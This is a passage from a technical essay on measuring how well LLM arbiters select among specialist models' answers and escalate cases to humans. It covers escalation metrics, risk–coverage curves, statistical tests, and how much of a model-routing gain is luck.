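Selecting cases for disagreement causes a similar distortion. Most of ASlib's early collections came from studies where choosing among programs had already proved useful, and a perfect chooser did much better than the best single program. Such collections are good for comparing choosers, but they exaggerate how much a typical user would gain from using a chooser.

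### What replay cannot show

Replay works best when the arbiter makes one decision and the case ends. In a longer task, each decision changes what happens next. Suppose the library records a repair in which the system followed specialist A's advice to replace a bearing. If a new arbiter follows specialist B and adjusts the motor instead, the library has no record of how the motor would then behave. Storing every possibility quickly becomes impractical, because three specialists and eight steps allow 6,561 sequences of choices.

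Yang and colleagues partly solve this by running tasks to completion while they create the labels. They sort 11 models into four groups by price and ability, and look for the cheapest group that can handle each step:

1. Start with a task that a strong model completed successfully.
2. At the first step, try a cheaper model, with the strong model doing all the later steps.
3. Accept the cheaper model if the whole task still succeeds without needing more calls. Otherwise, try a model from the next group up.
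4. Keep the accepted choice and repeat the process for the next step.

An LLM suggests where to start the search, but a step is labelled with a cheaper group only if a run using that group succeeds. This check mattered because, when the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to choose a group for each step of some software repair tasks, it picked the strongest group for only 7 of the 147 steps labelled as needing it.

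A person reviewed 64 of the labels and lowered one. When the researchers repeated five selected steps three times each, using a model from the labelled group, four of the five steps failed once. A label therefore means that a model succeeded at least once, not that it will do so reliably. The researchers also left out tasks that the strong model failed. This makes sense for finding the cheapest adequate model, but an arbiter library needs those tasks to test whether the arbiter calls a human.

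They also compared stored tests with live ones. One rule-based router chose a model below the labelled group at least once in 39 of 40 stored software tasks, so the stored test counted all 39 as failures. In live runs on 100 other software tasks, the same router succeeded on 73 and Opus 4.6 alone on 74. An agent can probably recover from many weak steps, which a stored test can't show. The live tasks came from only two software projects, so they may also have been easier for the router.

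The labels were still useful for training. A router that learned from them solved 75 of the 100 live tasks for $25.66, compared with $54.73 for Opus alone. Engineers could similarly use replay to develop a multi-step arbiter, then run the most promising versions on live tasks in a safe test environment.

Replay also stops when the arbiter calls a human. Engineers can estimate how often the human would have solved the case by giving reviewers a sample of scenarios under realistic conditions and storing their decisions alongside the specialists' answers.

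## Which measurements show correct selection and correct escalation?

Suppose engineers run an arbiter on 1,000 labelled scenarios with two specialists, A and B. The table groups the invented results by which specialist was right. The arbiter can only pick an answer or escalate, and no scenario requires a human for policy reasons.

| Which specialist was right | Scenarios | Arbiter right | Arbiter wrong | Escalated |
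|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 600 | 590 | 0 | 10 |
| Only A | 150 | 110 | 20 | 20 |
| Only B | 100 | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| Neither | 150 | 0 | 90 | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | 750 | 145 | 105 |

Five rates follow from these counts:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 895 / 1,000 | 89.5% |
| Accuracy on answered cases | 750 / 895 | 83.8% |
| Correct selection where exactly one specialist was right | 160 / 250 | 64% |
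| Escalation recall: share of neither-right cases that the arbiter escalated | 60 / 150 | 40% |
| Escalation precision: share of escalations where neither was right | 60 / 105 | 57% |

Accuracy on answered cases means little without coverage, the share of cases answered, because an arbiter can raise its accuracy by escalating difficult cases. Lim, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Sensor-Free Shockable Rhythm Classification During CPR Using the Existing ECG Channel*, describe a commercial defibrillator algorithm that gives no decision in about 30% of analyses and whose published accuracy excludes them. When they test their own system, they include undecided recordings in the total. Including escalated cases in the same way would lower the arbiter's accuracy from 83.8% to 75%, or 750 right answers out of 1,000.

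The arbiter's 64% for correct selection is only four points better than always picking A, which was right in 150 of those 250 scenarios (60%). The 64% counts the 35 escalated scenarios as failures. Among the 215 where the arbiter picked an answer, it was right in 74%, compared with 60% for A. Both measurements are useful because an arbiter that escalates often can score badly on the first and well on the second.

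Recall and precision also need to appear together. Escalating all 1,000 scenarios would give a recall of 100% and a precision of 15%.

### When is an escalation correct?

The precision figure counts 45 escalations as unnecessary because at least one candidate answer was right. In ten of them both specialists were right, so escalating wasted the human's time. The other 35 are less clear because only one specialist was right, and escalating prevented an error if the arbiter would otherwise have picked the wrong one.

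Engineers can find out by having the arbiter record the answer it would have given if it couldn't escalate. If that answer was wrong in 20 of the 35, then 80 of the 105 escalations prevented an error, and precision by this definition is 76%.

The two definitions correspond to different questions, whether the chosen answer is right and whether any candidate is right. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, show that a good signal for one can be a poor signal for the other. In one test, a search program ranked 5,183 scientific abstracts by relevance to each of 300 claims. The gap between the top two scores was better than the top score at showing whether the first result was relevant. The researchers then removed abstracts so that some claims had no relevant result at all. The gap was the worst of three signals for detecting those claims.

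The gap fails there because it stays the same when all the scores rise or fall by the same amount. Two candidates scored 0.9 and 0.5 have the same gap as two scored 0.5 and 0.1, but the second pair is more likely to contain no good answer. An arbiter that escalates when its top two scores are close could miss such cases, so engineers should measure its escalations by both definitions.

Some studies score escalation against a third target, disagreement among human raters. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) had five LLM agents with different instructions decide whether to remove online comments. Their method compares the agents' written reasons as well as their decisions, and focuses on comments where the agents give similar reasons but reach different conclusions. They tested whether it could find the quarter of comments on which human raters disagreed most.

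AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen contested comment gets a higher escalation score than a randomly chosen uncontested one, so guessing gives 0.5. The method scored 0.72, compared with 0.66 for the agents' votes alone and 0.61 for a single agent's stated confidence. This is evidence that the method finds contested comments, which may be the right ones to escalate in content moderation, but it doesn't show how well the method finds the agents' mistakes.

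### What a single accuracy figure hides

If A's answer is the default, the worked table contains 35 missed corrections (in the row where only B was right) and 20 harmful acceptances (in the row where only A was right). A second arbiter could have these numbers the other way round:

| | First arbiter | Second arbiter |
|---|---|---|
| Missed corrections | 35 | 20 |
| Harmful acceptances | 20 | 35 |
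| Right answers | 750 | 750 |
| Escalations | 105 | 105 |

The two arbiters have the same coverage, accuracy and cost, but they would perform differently if the mix of cases changed. Suppose in real use only A is right in 200 of every 1,000 cases, and only B is right in 50. If each arbiter kept its success rate in each row, the first would get about 172 of those 250 cases right and the second about 159. The arbiters would also differ if one kind of mistake did more harm than another, for example if A tended to miss faults and B tended to raise false alarms.

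Kim's explicit instruction to arbitrate made a trade of this kind, with fewer harmful acceptances, more missed corrections and little change in accuracy.

Accuracy can also stay almost the same when escalation changes. In another of Sheshanarayana and Magar's set-ups, a single specialist checked each request for policy violations, hidden harm and a need for oversight, then advised a final decision-maker. Average accuracy was 59.9%, compared with 59.1% for an LLM working alone, but the share of cases escalated unnecessarily rose from 3.8% to 15.8%.

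They also counted how often the final decision-maker sided with a lone specialist against the other two. Mistral Small followed a lone recommendation to escalate 69.8% of the time and a lone recommendation to comply 0.2% of the time. Counts like these can show that an arbiter favours one action regardless of the evidence.

Sorting results by how many candidates were right also helps locate the failures. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) does this for a system that combines three models' answers to research questions. An LLM judge checked each answer against a list of requirements.

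| Models that met the requirement | Requirements | Share met by the combined answer |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1,585 | 99.1% |
| Two | 582 | 85.7% |
| One | 419 | 51.1% |
| None | 933 | 2.3% |

The combined answers met 65.5% of the requirements. About three quarters of the failures came from the bottom row, where there was nothing to select. Better models would help most with those failures, while better selection could recover at most the other quarter. Selection was still weak (51.1%) when only one model had found something.

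### Comparing the arbiter with specialist A

Specialist A is right in 600 + 150 = 750 scenarios, so always using A gives as many right automatic answers as the arbiter. A gets the other 250 wrong, while the arbiter gets 145 wrong and escalates 105. In the totals, the arbiter's only gain over A is that 105 wrong answers become escalations.

Compared with always choosing A, the arbiter gained 50 right answers by choosing B when only B was right, and lost 20 by choosing B when only A was right. It also escalated 30 scenarios that A had right, which cancelled the net gain of 30.

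If each wrong answer adds 10 penalty points, each review adds 1 and the human is always right, A alone gets 250 × 10 = 2,500 points and the arbiter gets 145 × 10 + 105 = 1,555. Escalating the same 105 scenarios but using A's answer everywhere else would have left 175 wrong answers, for a total of 175 × 10 + 105 = 1,855 points. Escalation therefore accounts for 645 points of the 945-point reduction, and choosing between the specialists accounts for the other 300.

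The result depends on the cost ratio, so a report should give several. Sending every scenario to a human is a useful comparison too:

| Cost of a wrong answer, in reviews | Always use A | Arbiter | Human reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 395 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 1,250 | 830 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 2,500 | 1,555 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 5,000 | 3,005 | 1,000 |

The arbiter beats A whenever an error is worse than a review. *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević, 2015) gives the general rule that if two systems give the same number of right answers, the one that rejects more cases is better, because its extra rejections replace errors.

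But at a ratio of 10, the arbiter costs more than having a human review everything. Under the cost rule, it should act on an answer only if that answer is at least 90% likely to be right. Its answers are right only 83.8% of the time, so it should escalate far more often. The arbiter is the cheapest of the three options only when an error costs between 1 and about 6.2 times as much as a review. Above that range, the current arbiter is useful only if there aren't enough reviewers or if they make enough mistakes themselves.

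When nobody can agree on how harmful errors are compared with unnecessary reviews, Condessa and colleagues suggest measuring *classification quality*, the share of cases where the system either gave a right answer or rejected an answer that would have been wrong. Counting the 80 escalations that prevented an error, the arbiter scores 83% and A scores 75%. An unnecessary review lowers the score as much as a wrong answer does, so this measure doesn't suit a task where errors are much more harmful.

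### Letting specialist A escalate too

Comparing an arbiter that can escalate with a specialist that can't is unfair. Specialist A could also escalate the cases where its own confidence is lowest, without a second specialist or an arbiter. The fair baseline is A escalating the same number of scenarios, here 105. How well it does depends on how many of its errors are among them:

| A's errors among its 105 escalations | Wrong answers left | Cost at a ratio of 10 |
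|---|---|---|
| 26 (about what chance would give) | 224 | 2,345 |
| 60 | 190 | 2,005 |
| 75 | 175 | 1,855 |
| 105 (perfect confidence) | 145 | 1,555 |

In this example, A can at best match the arbiter's accuracy. Jiang and colleagues use a simple limit to check this in advance. If a specialist is right in a share *p* of all cases and answers a share *c* of them, its accuracy on answered cases can't exceed *p* / *c*. For A, that limit is 0.75 / 0.895, or 83.8%, the same as the arbiter's accuracy. Better confidence scores can change which of A's answers the system accepts, but they can't make more of A's answers correct.

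Comparing the arbiter with the baseline still shows how much it is worth. If A's confidence catches 75 errors, the arbiter saves 300 units per 1,000 scenarios instead of 945. To be worth using, the arbiter and specialist B together would then have to cost less than 0.3 reviews per scenario.

Comparing the two systems at one escalation rate isn't quite enough, because that rate may be a bad choice for both. If A could catch 200 of its 250 errors by escalating 300 scenarios, it would cost 800, about half as much as the arbiter at its current setting. The arbiter might also improve by escalating more. Engineers should compare the two at several escalation rates, and also with each at its best threshold for the stated costs, choosing those thresholds on scenarios not used in the comparison.

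Lim and colleagues made a matched comparison of this kind, using a system that decides whether a patient's heart rhythm needs a shock during chest compressions. One neural network makes a decision, a second checks it, and the system gives no decision if they disagree. The researchers compared this with a single network that withheld the same number of decisions based on its own confidence. With no added noise, 2.82% of the decisions were wrong with two networks and 2.94% with one. The two-network system had a lower error rate in all 12 test conditions, by an average of 0.25 percentage points. All the conditions used the same patients, so they are not 12 independent confirmations, but the comparison isolates the value of the second network.

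Random escalation is another useful baseline. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested JEV, an inexpensive model that judges answers and reports probabilities without writing any text. When JEV's confidence is low, the system passes the case to GPT-6, a stronger model, instead of to a human. This reached 90.2% accuracy, slightly above the 90.0% of GPT-6 alone, for a third of the fee. Passing on random cases for the same total fee reached 89.0%. JEV alone was about 1.7 points below GPT-6, so some of the improvement came from using the stronger model more. The 1.2-point gap between random and confidence-based selection came from choosing the right cases to pass on.

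*Harnessing Disagreement* (McDonnell, Singh and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard a result is to interpret without a matched baseline. Two conventional classifiers rated the severity of 82,332 records of network traffic, and an arbiter sent 6.8% of them to an analyst. When the classifiers disagreed, the arbiter chose the more severe rating. The main measure was how often the system underrated a threat's severity. This happened in 1.70% of cases if the analyst was always right, compared with 4.80% when the system averaged the classifiers' probabilities.

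None of the baselines could escalate. The best of them, a single model called CatBoost, underrated 2.13% of cases. If it escalated 6.8% of its cases to the same perfect analyst, it would need to catch only about a fifth of those errors to reach 1.70%. That seems achievable with a reasonable confidence score, so the study doesn't establish that the two-classifier system is safer than CatBoost with escalation. McDonnell and colleagues also report that the arbiter underrated 1.75% of the cases decided automatically, so its low rate doesn't depend on assuming a perfect analyst.

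### Risk–coverage curves

A *risk–coverage curve* shows every combination of coverage and accuracy that an arbiter can reach as its threshold is adjusted. To draw it, engineers sort the scenarios by confidence, highest first, and accept them one at a time. After each one, they plot the share accepted (coverage) against the error rate among those accepted (*selective risk*). The arbiter in the worked table gives one point, at 89.5% coverage and 16.2% risk. To draw the rest, engineers need a confidence score for every scenario and the answer the arbiter would have given in the ones it escalated.

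*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) gives points on a real curve. In prediction markets, people bet on questions about future events, and someone has to decide afterwards which side won. LLM agents did this for 1,189 questions:

| Questions answered without a human | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous agents with high confidence | 47.4% | 97.87% |
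| All unanimous agents | 82.3% | 88.34% |
| All questions | 100% | About 83% |

The average accuracy in the second row hides weaker results on the newly added questions, because it combines them with the easy ones. The added questions are 34.9% of the total, and the agents got only about 75% of them right. Per 1,000 questions, moving from the first row to the second saves 349 reviews and adds about 86 errors. With accurate reviewers, this is worthwhile only if preventing one error is worth less than the effort of about four reviews. For choosing a threshold, accuracy on the cases it would add matters more than average accuracy.

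### Reducing the curve to one number

Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it (AURC), which is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets AURC as the risk to expect if coverage were chosen at random, which few organisations would do. A hospital with enough staff to review 10% of cases needs the system to answer the other 90%, so it has little use for an average that includes the risk at 5% coverage.

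Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, criticise AURC for giving too much weight to the most confident errors. They propose an alternative, AUGRC, which divides the number of accepted errors by all cases instead of only the accepted ones. The difference is easy to see with ten cases and one error:

| Position of the error, from most confident | AURC | AUGRC |
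|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.293 | 0.100 |
| 2nd | 0.193 | 0.090 |
| 10th | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Moving the error from first to second place cuts AURC by a third but AUGRC by only a tenth. If the top case is an error, the selective risk starts at 100% and falls slowly. One confident answer to a wrongly labelled scenario in the library can therefore give a good arbiter a poor AURC. On a collection of small photographs, Traub and colleagues found that AURC gave a better score to a method with lower accuracy and a worse ranking of its errors. The most confident errors of both methods were on photographs that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

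An earlier attempt to fix AURC, called e-AURC, subtracts the area that a perfect ranking would have. It was meant to measure only the quality of the confidence scores, but it still depends on the system's accuracy. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three of 13 confidence methods on five of six image collections.

AUGRC has a simple formula. If *a* is the accuracy when the system answers everything, and AUROC is the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, then

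AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × *a* × (1 − *a*) + (1 − *a*)² / 2

For specialist A, with *a* = 0.75, this gives 0.125 for random confidence and 0.031 for perfect confidence. When engineers compare several confidence scores for the same answers, *a* is fixed, so AUGRC gives the same ranking as AUROC. AUGRC adds information when accuracy also differs, as it may between A and the arbiter.

No area measure can replace the result at the threshold the system will use. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) points out that a policy can score better on area because it does well at 50–70% coverage, yet do worse at 80%. Similarly, in Wawer and Chudziak's results, a trained classifier had a slightly higher AUROC than their method (0.73 against 0.72) but a lower F1 at the chosen threshold (0.56 against 0.59).

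The range of coverage used to calculate the area can also affect the result. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce a study that hadn't stated this range. The researchers calculated the area over the full range and again up to 73.7% coverage. For one model on school mathematics problems, the original method beat all the simple alternatives only with the shorter range.

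### What to report

A report on an arbiter should include at least:

- the full table of counts, with a row for each combination of right and wrong specialists, and separate rows for cases that policy reserves for a human
- the same table for each important type of scenario
- the total cost at several stated ratios, with the assumed accuracy of the human
- the best single specialist on the same scenarios, once without escalation and once escalating as many cases as the arbiter

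Each rate also needs a confidence interval. If the threshold is adjustable, a risk–coverage curve for the arbiter and the specialist lets readers weigh errors against escalations for themselves. An accuracy target does not replace that weighing. Li and colleagues chose thresholds that kept accuracy no more than two points below GPT-6's, and note that such a rule sets a tolerance for errors without assigning them a weight.

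The breakdown by type matters because one threshold can suit some cases and fail on others. JEV could stay within half a point of GPT-6 without handing off any cases from a collection of ordinary comparisons between answers. To stay as close on harder material, it had to hand off 11% of cases in a test of factual accuracy and 90% in a collection of difficult mathematics, coding and reasoning problems.

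For some types of case, no confidence threshold will be good enough. Jiang and colleagues asked eight small LLMs to diagnose rare diseases from patients' symptoms. The models' first suggestion was right about 40% of the time for the less rare diseases, but for the rarest, even the best model was right only 4.6% of the time. If that model had perfect confidence scores and answered only a tenth of the rarest cases, more than half of its answers would still be wrong.

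## How much of a measured gain is real?

If an arbiter escalates all 60 must-escalate cases in a library to a human, its true miss rate could still be as high as 4.9%. An arbiter that misses one such case in 20 has nearly a 5% chance of escalating all 60.

### Sample size and rare cases

If the true miss rate is *r* and the cases are independent, the chance of no misses in *n* cases is (1 − *r*)^*n*. The one-sided 95% limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

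*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

When there are some misses, the same reasoning gives the highest rate at which so few would still occur 5% of the time:

| Must-escalate cases | Misses | Observed miss rate | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 0% | 4.9% |
| 300 | 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 60 | 3 | 5% | 12.4% |
| 300 | 15 | 5% | 7.6% |

If a workplace handles 10,000 cases a day and 2% of them need a human, an arbiter with a miss rate of 4.9% misses about ten of those 200 cases a day, and one with a rate of 1.0% misses two.

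These limits depend on the number of must-escalate cases, not the total size of the library. If 2% of scenarios must be escalated, a random library of 3,000 contains about 60 such cases. Adding 10,000 scenarios that don't need a human would give a better estimate of unnecessary escalations, but the limit on misses would stay at 4.9%. This is the main argument for enriching a library with rare cases. Even with enrichment, showing a miss rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 must-escalate cases with no misses.

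Medical researchers have the same problem when a drug trial records no serious side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the "rule of three" for samples of more than 30, which puts the 95% upper limit on the true rate at 3/*n*. For 60 cases that is 5%, close to the exact figure. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a formula that also works at other confidence levels. If there are no misses in 60 cases, the true miss rate could be as high as 7.4% at 99% confidence.

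The formula in many textbooks, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, fails here. With no misses, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such formulas for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. One alternative it describes, the Clopper–Pearson interval, contains every rate that an exact test can't reject. The limits in the table are the upper ends of one-sided Clopper–Pearson intervals.

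### Comparing two arbiters on the same scenarios

Suppose a new arbiter gets 160 of 200 scenarios right and the old one gets 152. Scenarios that both got right, or both got wrong, say nothing about which arbiter is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the scenarios where exactly one was right, and asks how often a fair coin would split them at least as unevenly. The same four-point gain can be weak or fairly strong evidence:

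| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 146 | 151 |
| Only the new arbiter right | 14 | 9 |
| Only the old arbiter right | 6 | 1 |
| Both wrong | 34 | 39 |
| Exact McNemar *p*-value | 0.12 | 0.02 |

A fair coin gives a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 in about 12% of runs of 20 tosses, and one at least as uneven as 9 to 1 in about 2% of runs of 10 tosses. Treating the two arbiters' scores as if they came from separate sets of scenarios ignores this difference. For the 14 to 6 split, it also gives an interval of about 8 points either side of the gain, compared with 4 points for a paired calculation.

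With five or fewer informative scenarios, the test can't reach the usual 5% significance level, because even a 5–0 split has a *p*-value of 0.0625. The planning figures in *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing whether LLMs treat groups equally, suggest that even nine informative pairs can reliably reveal a difference only if about 91% of them tend to go the same way. With 15 pairs, the figure is 84%.

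Engineers can estimate in advance how many scenarios they need. If exactly one arbiter is right in a share *d* of scenarios and the true gain is *g*, then an 80% chance of detecting the gain requires about

*n* = (1.96 × √*d* + 0.84 × √(*d* − *g*²))² / *g*²

With *d* at 10%, a gain of four points needs about 490 scenarios and a gain of two points about 1,960.

The test can also show that an arbiter does harm. Shihab and colleagues compared the best of eight small models with an arbiter that picks the most confident of the eight models' answers. On 200 school mathematics questions, the arbiter corrected 16 of the best model's wrong answers but replaced 39 of its right answers with wrong ones. Because they ran eight such comparisons, and one could look significant by luck, they adjusted the *p*-values with Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest by eight, the next smallest by seven, and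 so on. The mathematics result remained significant, with an adjusted *p*-value of 0.021.

A second result lost statistical significance after the correction. On general knowledge questions, a vote among the eight models fixed 22 wrong answers and spoiled 42 right ones. The *p*-value for that split was about 0.017 before the correction and 0.118 after it.

### Resampling by recording source

McNemar's test assumes that the scenarios are independent, but recordings of the same motor usually aren't. Suppose the 200 scenarios in the second version above are 25 recordings from each of eight motors, and all nine of the new arbiter's wins come from motor 1. Those wins are then evidence only that the new arbiter does better on that motor.

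A *bootstrap* that resamples whole motors takes this into account:

1. Draw eight motors at random from the eight in the library, returning each to the pool after it is drawn. Some will appear twice and others not at all.
2. Calculate the new arbiter's gain on all the recordings from the motors drawn.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the gains.

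Motor 1 is missing from about 34% of the draws, and in those the new arbiter's gain is zero or negative. The 95% interval therefore includes zero, although McNemar's test gave a *p*-value of 0.02. Resampling individual recordings instead of whole motors would hide the gain's dependence on Motor 1, because most draws would contain several of the nine wins.

*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples whole groups this way. It also treats repeated answers to one question as a group, because counting them as separate evidence makes the results look too certain. With only eight motors, even the grouped interval is rough, which is partly why Kim's bearing results were inconclusive.

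Grouping also weakens the limits on missed escalations. The formula for converting correlated voters to a smaller number of independent ones also works approximately for correlated scenarios. If the 60 must-escalate cases are ten from each of six machines, with a correlation of 0.3 within a machine, they carry about as much information as 16 independent cases. With no misses in 16 independent cases, the true miss rate could still be up to 17%.

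A bootstrap can also mislead when the arbiters differ on very few scenarios. In *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026), a bootstrap interval for one comparison excluded zero, but the exact McNemar test gave p = 0.0625, which is the value when five cases differ and all favour the same system. When every difference favours the same system, almost every resample does too. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of email agents, uses the exact test for this reason. The choice matters much less with plenty of data. In simulations with 500 paired answers in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), the exact test detected real differences only about 3 percentage points less often than the bootstrap.

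### Running the same test twice

All of these methods deal with luck in the choice of scenarios. Hosted models add another source of luck, because they can answer the same question differently on another run. Lee (2026) measured the effect of this variation in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*. Fourteen models answered 294 questions across seven task types in Korean, English and Hindi. Lee then repeated the whole test with the same prompts and random seed, using the models' most deterministic setting.

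Of the 4,116 scores, 221 (5.37%) changed, 115 from right to wrong and 106 from wrong to right. The rate varied widely by task and model. About 12% of scores on programming tasks changed, compared with one of 588 in mathematics. None of Gemini 3.7 Flash's scores changed, while DeepSeek V4 Flash had 32 changes in 294 questions.

Because the changes went in both directions, totals moved less than individual scores. Claude Opus 5 had 11 changes, but its total rose only from 249 to 252. Lee treats any difference in accuracy of 5.37% or less as unresolved, which is cautious because that figure counts changes that mostly cancel out. A more direct test would be to run each system several times and see how far its total moves. With an LLM arbiter, engineers can do this by replay.

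A change of just three questions can alter which model is the baseline. Lee compared the models under ten reasonable scoring rules, which differed in which run they used, how they treated answers cut off by a length limit, and which languages they included. Five different models came first under at least one rule, and the lead was never more than 2.72 percentage points. An arbiter's reported gain of a point or two over "the best single specialist" may therefore depend on how the researchers chose that specialist.

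### A fixed table that recovers most of the gap

Lee's main question was why routers stay so far below the oracle. To reduce the effect of run-to-run changes, Lee counted a model as right on a question only if it was right in both runs:

| Method of choosing | Right answers out of 294 |
|---|---|
| Best single model, Claude Opus 5 | 245 |
| Best model for each language | 248 |
| Best model for each type of task | 266 |
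| Best model for each combination of task and language | 268 |
| Oracle | 274 |

The gap between the best model and the oracle is 29 questions, and a fixed table by task type recovers 21 of them. Adding language recovers two more. Seven of the eight questions that the task table doesn't recover are programming tasks.

Lee built the table from the same 294 questions used to score it, so some of the 21 are probably luck. Suppose the 14 models were equally good, each right 83% of the time, with independent errors. On a group of 42 questions, the luckiest model would score about four above the average, which adds up to about 29 over seven groups. The luckiest model over all 294 questions would score only about 11 above the average. The table would therefore seem to beat the best single model by about 18 questions by luck alone.

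Real models tend to find the same questions hard, which reduces the effect of luck, so 18 is closer to a worst case than an estimate. But without testing on new questions, nobody can tell how many of the 21 would remain. Each task type also came from a single dataset, so the table may partly reflect quirks of those datasets.

The cost saving looks more reliable. Lee adopted a version of the table that ignores a one-question lead if it doesn't hold up in both runs and a cheaper model is available. This version got 262 questions right for an average of $3.33 per run, compared with 245 for $7.69 with Opus 5. Its more expensive run cost $3.60, while Opus's cheaper run cost $7.07. Another version, which sends all programming tasks to Grok 4.3, got 259 right for $0.51. On this evidence, chance could easily explain the three-answer gap between the two versions, but not the gap in price.

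### How much of an oracle gap is luck?

The oracle counts a question as solved if any model got it right, however unlikely that was to happen again. *How Much of the Routing Gap Is Real?* (Chen, 2026) gives an extreme example in which ten models each have a 10% chance of solving a question. If each makes one independent attempt, there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.9^10), so the oracle scores 65% on questions like this. A router has to choose a model in advance and will be right 10% of the time whichever it chooses, so the other 55 points of the oracle's score are luck.

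To measure this luck on real questions, Chen had 11 open models answer each question 30 times. This gives an estimate of each model's chance of success on that question. The highest of these is the best that a router could achieve there, and averaging it over all questions gives a ceiling that doesn't depend on lucky answers:

| | School mathematics | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 96.0% | 77.3% |
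| Most reliable model for each question | 98.9% | 83.7% |
| Oracle with one attempt per model | 99.3% | 87.3% |
| Share of the oracle gap that is luck | 12% (interval 6–19%) | 36% (interval 31–42%) |

These shares come from the first version of the paper, published in July 2026. In a later revision, Chen rescored the answers and stopped reporting the shares, but the amount of luck hardly changed. It was 0.4 points for school mathematics, 3.5 for competition mathematics and 5.1 for a set of graduate-level science questions. All of the luck in competition mathematics came from 113 of the 500 questions, where no model was right every time and at least two were right some of the time.

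An arbiter can pick a lucky right answer if it recognises it among the candidates. But lucky answers aren't evidence that the specialists have different strengths, because repeated attempts by one model produce them too. In competition mathematics, a perfect checker would be right 94.6% of the time when choosing among 11 attempts by the most reliable model for each question, compared with 87.4% when choosing among single attempts by each of the 11 models. No real system has a perfect checker or knows the most reliable model in advance, and majority voting reached only 82.4%. Still, engineers should compare a system of five specialists with five attempts by the best specialist, using the same arbiter for both.

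The share of a measured gain that is due to luck depends on how similar the models are. In a pool of three sizes of Qwen2.5, it was 24% in school mathematics and 44% in competition mathematics. In a pool with one model from each of eight families, it was 9% and 34%.

### When identical specialists seem to specialise

Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, tested a more extreme case by training five copies of one model on the same geometry problems, changing only the random seed. Each copy then answered each of 240 new problems 16 times. They counted a copy as covering a problem if at least 10% of its answers were right, or at least two of the 16. Choosing the best copy for each problem covered 11.3 percentage points more problems than using the best single copy for all of them, so the five copies seemed to have learned to solve different problems.

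Much of this gap can arise without any specialisation. Suppose every copy has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. A given copy will get two or more of its 16 answers right 19% of the time, but at least one of the five copies will do so 65% of the time. Picking the best result for each problem selects the lucky copy. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*, because the winner of a noisy comparison is usually not as good as its score.

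To measure the effect of chance, the researchers shuffled the 80 results for each problem and reassigned 16 to each of the five copies. This preserves each problem's difficulty but removes any real difference between the copies. Over 2,000 shuffles, the average gap was 9.6 points, so chance could account for most of the observed 11.3-point gap. The remaining 1.7 points could also be chance (*p* = 0.074).

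In a second check, the researchers used eight of each copy's sixteen answers to choose the best copy for each problem, then scored that copy on the other eight. The gap fell to 2.0 points. Engineers can run both checks before they build an arbiter or a router if they have a library that stores several answers from each specialist.

A negative result doesn't prove that the specialists are the same. In simulations with a true gap of about five points, the shuffling test detected the gap only half the time with 16 answers per copy, and 90% of the time with 64. Five points would be a useful gain for many systems, so a small test could lead engineers to give up too early.

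Cakiroglu and colleagues also created real specialists by training models longer on two different datasets. The gap was 5.4 points, compared with 3.2 from shuffling, and none of the 2,000 shuffles produced one as large. But routers gained nothing when a model only had to be right 10% of the time, because the model that was stronger overall met that standard more often on both kinds of problem. When a model had to be right 70% of the time, one router gained 3.8 points (interval 0.5 to 6.8). That was the only clear gain in 36 comparisons, so it needs repeating.

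### A gap that partly reproduced

Some specialisation persists in a second run. *VidRouteBench* (Wang, 2026) compared 16 ways of generating video from a written prompt. Each combines one of several open models with settings such as resolution and the number of processing steps. The most expensive costs about 120 times as much as the cheapest. The study rated the clips using an automatic score adjusted to match human preferences.

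To separate skill from luck, Wang generated clips for 150 prompts with four of these options, using two random seeds. Choosing the best option for each prompt and scoring it on the same clips gave a gain of 0.426 on the quality scale. When Wang chose with the first seed and scored with the second, the gain was 0.199. About 47% of the gain was therefore reproducible, and the rest came from luck with particular clips.

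A router could also use some of this specialisation. It improved quality by an average of 0.188 across a range of budgets, compared with 0.010 when Wang shuffled the training labels. But using the same analysis, Wang found almost no predictable specialisation among 12 closed video models. Wang suggests that the difference comes from the settings with fewer processing steps, which work well for some prompts but not others. That is plausible, but the two collections also contain different models, so it would be worth testing the 16 options again without those settings.

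A stricter oracle can give a cautious estimate of what is reproducible. *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-time Versatility of LLMs* (2026), which studies different ways of running a single model, counts a method as right on a question only if it succeeds in two independent attempts. Lee's rule likewise requires a right answer in both runs. Requiring two successes removes most lucky answers but also underrates good specialists, since one that is right 90% of the time succeeds twice only 81% of the time.

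### Four levels of performance

The oracle gap is often presented as the improvement that better selection could bring. Shihab and colleagues separate four levels of accuracy:

1. the best single model
2. the best router among those tested
3. the best possible use of the information the router receives
4. the oracle

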